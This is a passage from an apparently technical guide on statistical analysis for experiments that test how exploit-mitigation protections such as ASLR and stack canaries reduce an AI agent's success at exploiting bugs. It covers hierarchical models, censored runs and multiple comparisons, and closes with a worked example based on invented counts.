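More runs on one bug give a more precise answer about that bug. They don't show whether the protection would have the same effect on another one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error for ordinary test questions, and the same reasoning applies to bugs. With B bugs and m runs per bug in each state, the standard error of a protection's average effect on the whole bug class is

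√[(τ² + s²/m) / B]

Here τ is the standard deviation of the protection's true effect between bugs, and s² is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), the variance due to chance in individual runs. More runs per bug reduce only the second term, but more bugs reduce both. The next table assumes success rates of 50% and 30% and τ = 20 percentage points.

| Bugs | Runs per bug in each state | Total runs | Cost | Standard error for the class |
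|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | $6,000 | 21 points |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | $6,000 | 9 points |
| 50 | 2 | 200 | $6,000 | 7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | $60,000 | 7 points |

Testing fifty bugs with two runs in each state is about as informative as testing ten bugs with a hundred, and takes a tenth as many runs. But preparing each bug takes work, because it needs its own builds, checks and reference exploit, so ten to twenty bugs with about ten runs in each state may be the better choice.

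Data from a single bug would give a standard error of about 7 points, because they contain no information about other bugs. A similar mistake is to treat all runs as independent evidence about the class. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for the wider population of tasks was 7.3. For a conclusion about only those 20 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether the claim is about the tested bugs or the class.

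Bugs in the same program aren't fully independent either. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ten bugs in one program may likewise provide far less information than ten bugs in different programs. Data from one program can't show how much results vary between programs, so Qiu suggests estimating that variation from a pilot study or earlier results.

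#### Pairing within bugs

Every configuration should contain the same bugs. The analyst can then calculate the protection's effect on each bug and average the results, so that differences in bug difficulty cancel out. In one of Miller's examples, two models' scores on the same questions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. By his formula, comparing the scores question by question halves the variance of the estimated difference. The reduction could be larger in an on/off experiment, because the same model is tested in both states.

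Even with pairing, repeated runs can lower the smallest reliably detectable difference only to a certain point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers it from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, more answers per question could not bring it below 6.6.

### One model for all the runs

A hierarchical logistic model can use all the bugs and configurations at once. For bug j on a given configuration, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution with success rate p, and

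log[p/(1 − p)] = α + aⱼ − Σ(δᵢ + dᵢⱼ)xᵢ − Σγᵢₖxᵢxₖ

The first sum runs over the five protections and the second over their ten pairs.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The agent's log-odds of success on an average bug, averaged over the configurations |
| aⱼ | How much easier or harder bug j is than the average bug |
| xᵢ | +½ if protection i is on, −½ if it is off |
| δᵢ | The average marginal difficulty of protection i, as a drop in log-odds |
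| dᵢⱼ | How much more or less protection i hinders the agent on bug j than on average |
| γᵢₖ | The interaction of protections i and k, positive if they reinforce each other |

The model is hierarchical because it treats the aⱼ as draws from one normal distribution and the dᵢⱼ for each protection as draws from another, and estimates how widely each set varies. Each bug's estimate therefore moves towards the average for all bugs, and moves further when the bug has few runs. This effect, which Luettgau and colleagues call partial pooling, makes an extreme result from ten lucky or unlucky runs less misleading.

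Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models are worth the extra complexity. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. As the amount of data varied, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an agent changed about a quarter as much as the bootstrap's.

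A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. In several of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, the prior assumes that groups mostly vary by less than 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points around a 50% success rate. That prior is too narrow here, because a canary might do nothing on one bug and stop nearly every attempt on another. A prior that allows a spread of 1 or more in log-odds is safer. With only three or four bugs, the prior largely determines the estimated spread, so the analyst should try several priors.

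The equation leaves out interactions among three or more protections. If the agent fails only when NX, ASLR and CFI are all on, the model will fit some configurations badly. Comparing its predictions with the observed counts in all 32 configurations would help reveal this. Luettgau and colleagues also found that agents solved most tasks in one benchmark either every time or never. They used a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary more than an ordinary binomial model does. In an experiment with protections, this would also make the intervals better reflect the uncertainty if the equation leaves out a relevant effect.

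Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the analyst should use the fitted model to predict the success rate for each configuration and report the differences in percentage points.

#### Configurations with no successes

Suppose the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs without ASLR and in none of ten with it. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate of ASLR's effect, because a larger drop in log-odds always fits the data slightly better. The software may print a warning, or a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error. This problem will be common in experiments on strong protections.

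Firth's penalised regression keeps the estimate finite by slightly favouring moderate values. In this simple case, it is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to each configuration. The estimated drop in log-odds is then log(8.5/2.5) − log(0.5/10.5), or about 4.3. A Bayesian prior also keeps the estimate finite. With either method, the data provide only a lower limit on the effect in log-odds, and the upper limit depends on the penalty or the prior. The drop in success rate, 80 percentage points, needs no such correction.

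If most configurations have no successes, the analyst can compare stage scores instead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, used a proportional-odds model to analyse the furthest step each participant completed. This model extends logistic regression to ordered stages.

### Runs that stop before a success

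If an agent uses its full budget of 30 million tokens without succeeding, we know only that it would have needed more. Statisticians call such a run censored. Leaving it out, or recording it as a success at 30 million tokens, would make the protection look weaker than it is. A time-to-success analysis instead counts the run as unfinished up to 30 million tokens and assumes nothing about what would have happened after that.

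When every run has the same budget, this gives the curve of successes against effort described earlier. The Kaplan–Meier method extends this to runs that stop at different points. Suppose five runs end as follows:

| Tokens used | What happened | Runs still going before this point | Estimated share succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Success | 5 | 20% |
| 10 million | Server failure | 4 | 20% |
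| 15 million | Success | 3 | 47% |
| 20 million | Success | 2 | 73% |
| 30 million | Budget used up | 1 | 73% |

Counting the server failure as a failure by the agent would give 60%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the interrupted run had the same chance of eventually succeeding as the runs still going at that point. This is reasonable for a random server failure, but not for an agent that gives up, because it probably stopped when its chance of success was low. A run in which the agent gives up should stay in the analysis as one that never succeeds.

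To compare protections, the analyst can use a Cox model, which estimates how much each one reduces the agent's chance of succeeding in the next million tokens, given that it has not yet succeeded. The basic version assumes this reduction is the same throughout the run. A protection that delays the agent by a fixed 10 million tokens at the start and then has no effect would violate this assumption, so the analyst should also look at the curves.

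#### When to stop adding runs

Stopping after the first success inflates the estimated success rate. If an agent has a 20% chance per run and the experimenter keeps going until one run succeeds, successes divided by runs will average about 40%. The three runs that Heelan stopped early in his last setting are best treated as censored at the point where he stopped them.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as a difference looks significant causes a similar problem. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this. If that is too wasteful, the experimenter can keep adding runs until the intervals reach a width chosen beforehand, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian stopping rule and checks it by comparing shortened evaluations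 with the full 2,000 trials. Whatever the rule, the experiment should stop only after a complete round, so that every configuration has the same number of runs.

### Many comparisons

Five protections have five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. If none of these effects existed, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 54% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing each configuration against every other would take 496 comparisons and make false alarms much more likely.

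The simplest remedy is to name the main questions before the first run. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does this in a study of search and other settings, correcting its primary tests for multiple comparisons and treating the secondary ones as exploratory. In an experiment on five protections, the five main effects could be primary, perhaps with the interaction of NX and ASLR, which has a clear technical explanation. Dividing the 5% false-positive risk equally among five tests raises the requirement from 93 runs to 139 with each protection on, and as many with it off. Nine runs per configuration would be enough, which makes 288 runs and costs $8,640.

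Luettgau and colleagues argue that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed when one hierarchical model estimates all the effects together. This is reasonable for the effects on individual bugs, which the model pulls towards their average. It is less convincing for the five average effects. If each has its own wide prior, the model hardly changes the estimates, and picking out the largest still risks a false alarm.

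### Success in at least one of several attempts

Many evaluations report whether an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, often called pass@k. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. These are the results for ten attempts:

| Success rate per run, off and on | At least one success in ten, off and on | Difference per run | Difference in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 100% and 97% | 60 points | 3 points |
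| 50% and 30% | 99.9% and 97% | 20 points | 3 points |
| 10% and 2% | 65% and 18% | 8 points | 47 points |

The measure hides large differences between high success rates and magnifies small ones between low rates. Milletarì and Kundu report an example of the first problem, in which further training clearly raised a model's success rate on a single attempt, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with five attempts and had almost disappeared with 20.

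An attacker who can retry freely may well care more about the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) than about the chance of succeeding in one. The experimenter can estimate pass@10 from the same runs, but should also publish the number of successes and runs for every bug and configuration, which readers can't recover from pass@k alone. With those counts, they can calculate pass@k themselves.

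### An example from counts to conclusion

Suppose an experimenter tests ASLR and stack canaries on six stack overflows, each from a different program. With ten runs per bug on each of the four configurations, the experiment takes 240 runs and costs $7,200. The table gives invented counts of successes out of ten runs.

| Bug | Neither | Canary only | ASLR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
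| B | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Success rate | 88% | 70% | 57% | 23% |

If the experimenter reported only which bugs the agent exploited at least once, the score would be six out of six for the first three configurations and four out of six for the last, so each protection would seem useless on its own.

The analysis starts by estimating the effect within each bug. For bug A, ASLR lowered the count by two with the canary off and by seven with it on, so its average effect was 45 percentage points. The effects for the six bugs, in order, are 45, 45, 40, 10, 50 and 45 points. Their mean is 39 and their standard deviation is 15, which gives a standard error of 15/√6, or 6 points. With only six bugs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96. The same steps give the other two results.

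| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ASLR, average of canary off and on | 39 points | 24 to 55 |
| Canary, average of ASLR off and on | 26 points | 15 to 37 |
| Interaction | 15 points | −10 to 40 |

Both protections clearly hinder this agent on bugs of this kind, and both results would remain significant after correcting for three tests. Treating the 240 runs as independent would have narrowed the ASLR interval to 28–51 points and overstated how much we can conclude from the experiment about other bugs.

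ASLR lowered success on bug D by only 10 points, but this apparent exception may be due to chance. With ten runs per configuration, chance alone would give the six estimates a standard deviation of about 12 points, so most of their spread could be noise. A simple partial-pooling calculation moves the estimate for bug D from 10 points to about 31. If the agent's logs show that the program for bug D readily reveals its addresses, that would be a good reason to believe the exception is real.

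It is unclear from the data whether the two protections reinforce each other. ASLR lowered the success rate by 32 percentage points with the canary off and by 47 with it on, but the interval for the interaction includes zero. The size of the apparent interaction also depends on the scale used. For all six bugs together, ASLR lowered the log-odds of success by nearly the same amount with the canary off (1.8) as with it on (2.0).

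Six bugs are also very few. The statistical package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is a sensible default for an automatic tool, although here the agent did worse on all six bugs when each protection was turned on. Detecting an interaction of 15 points with 80% power would take about 21 bugs if the results varied as much as they did here, and would cost about $25,000 at ten runs per configuration.
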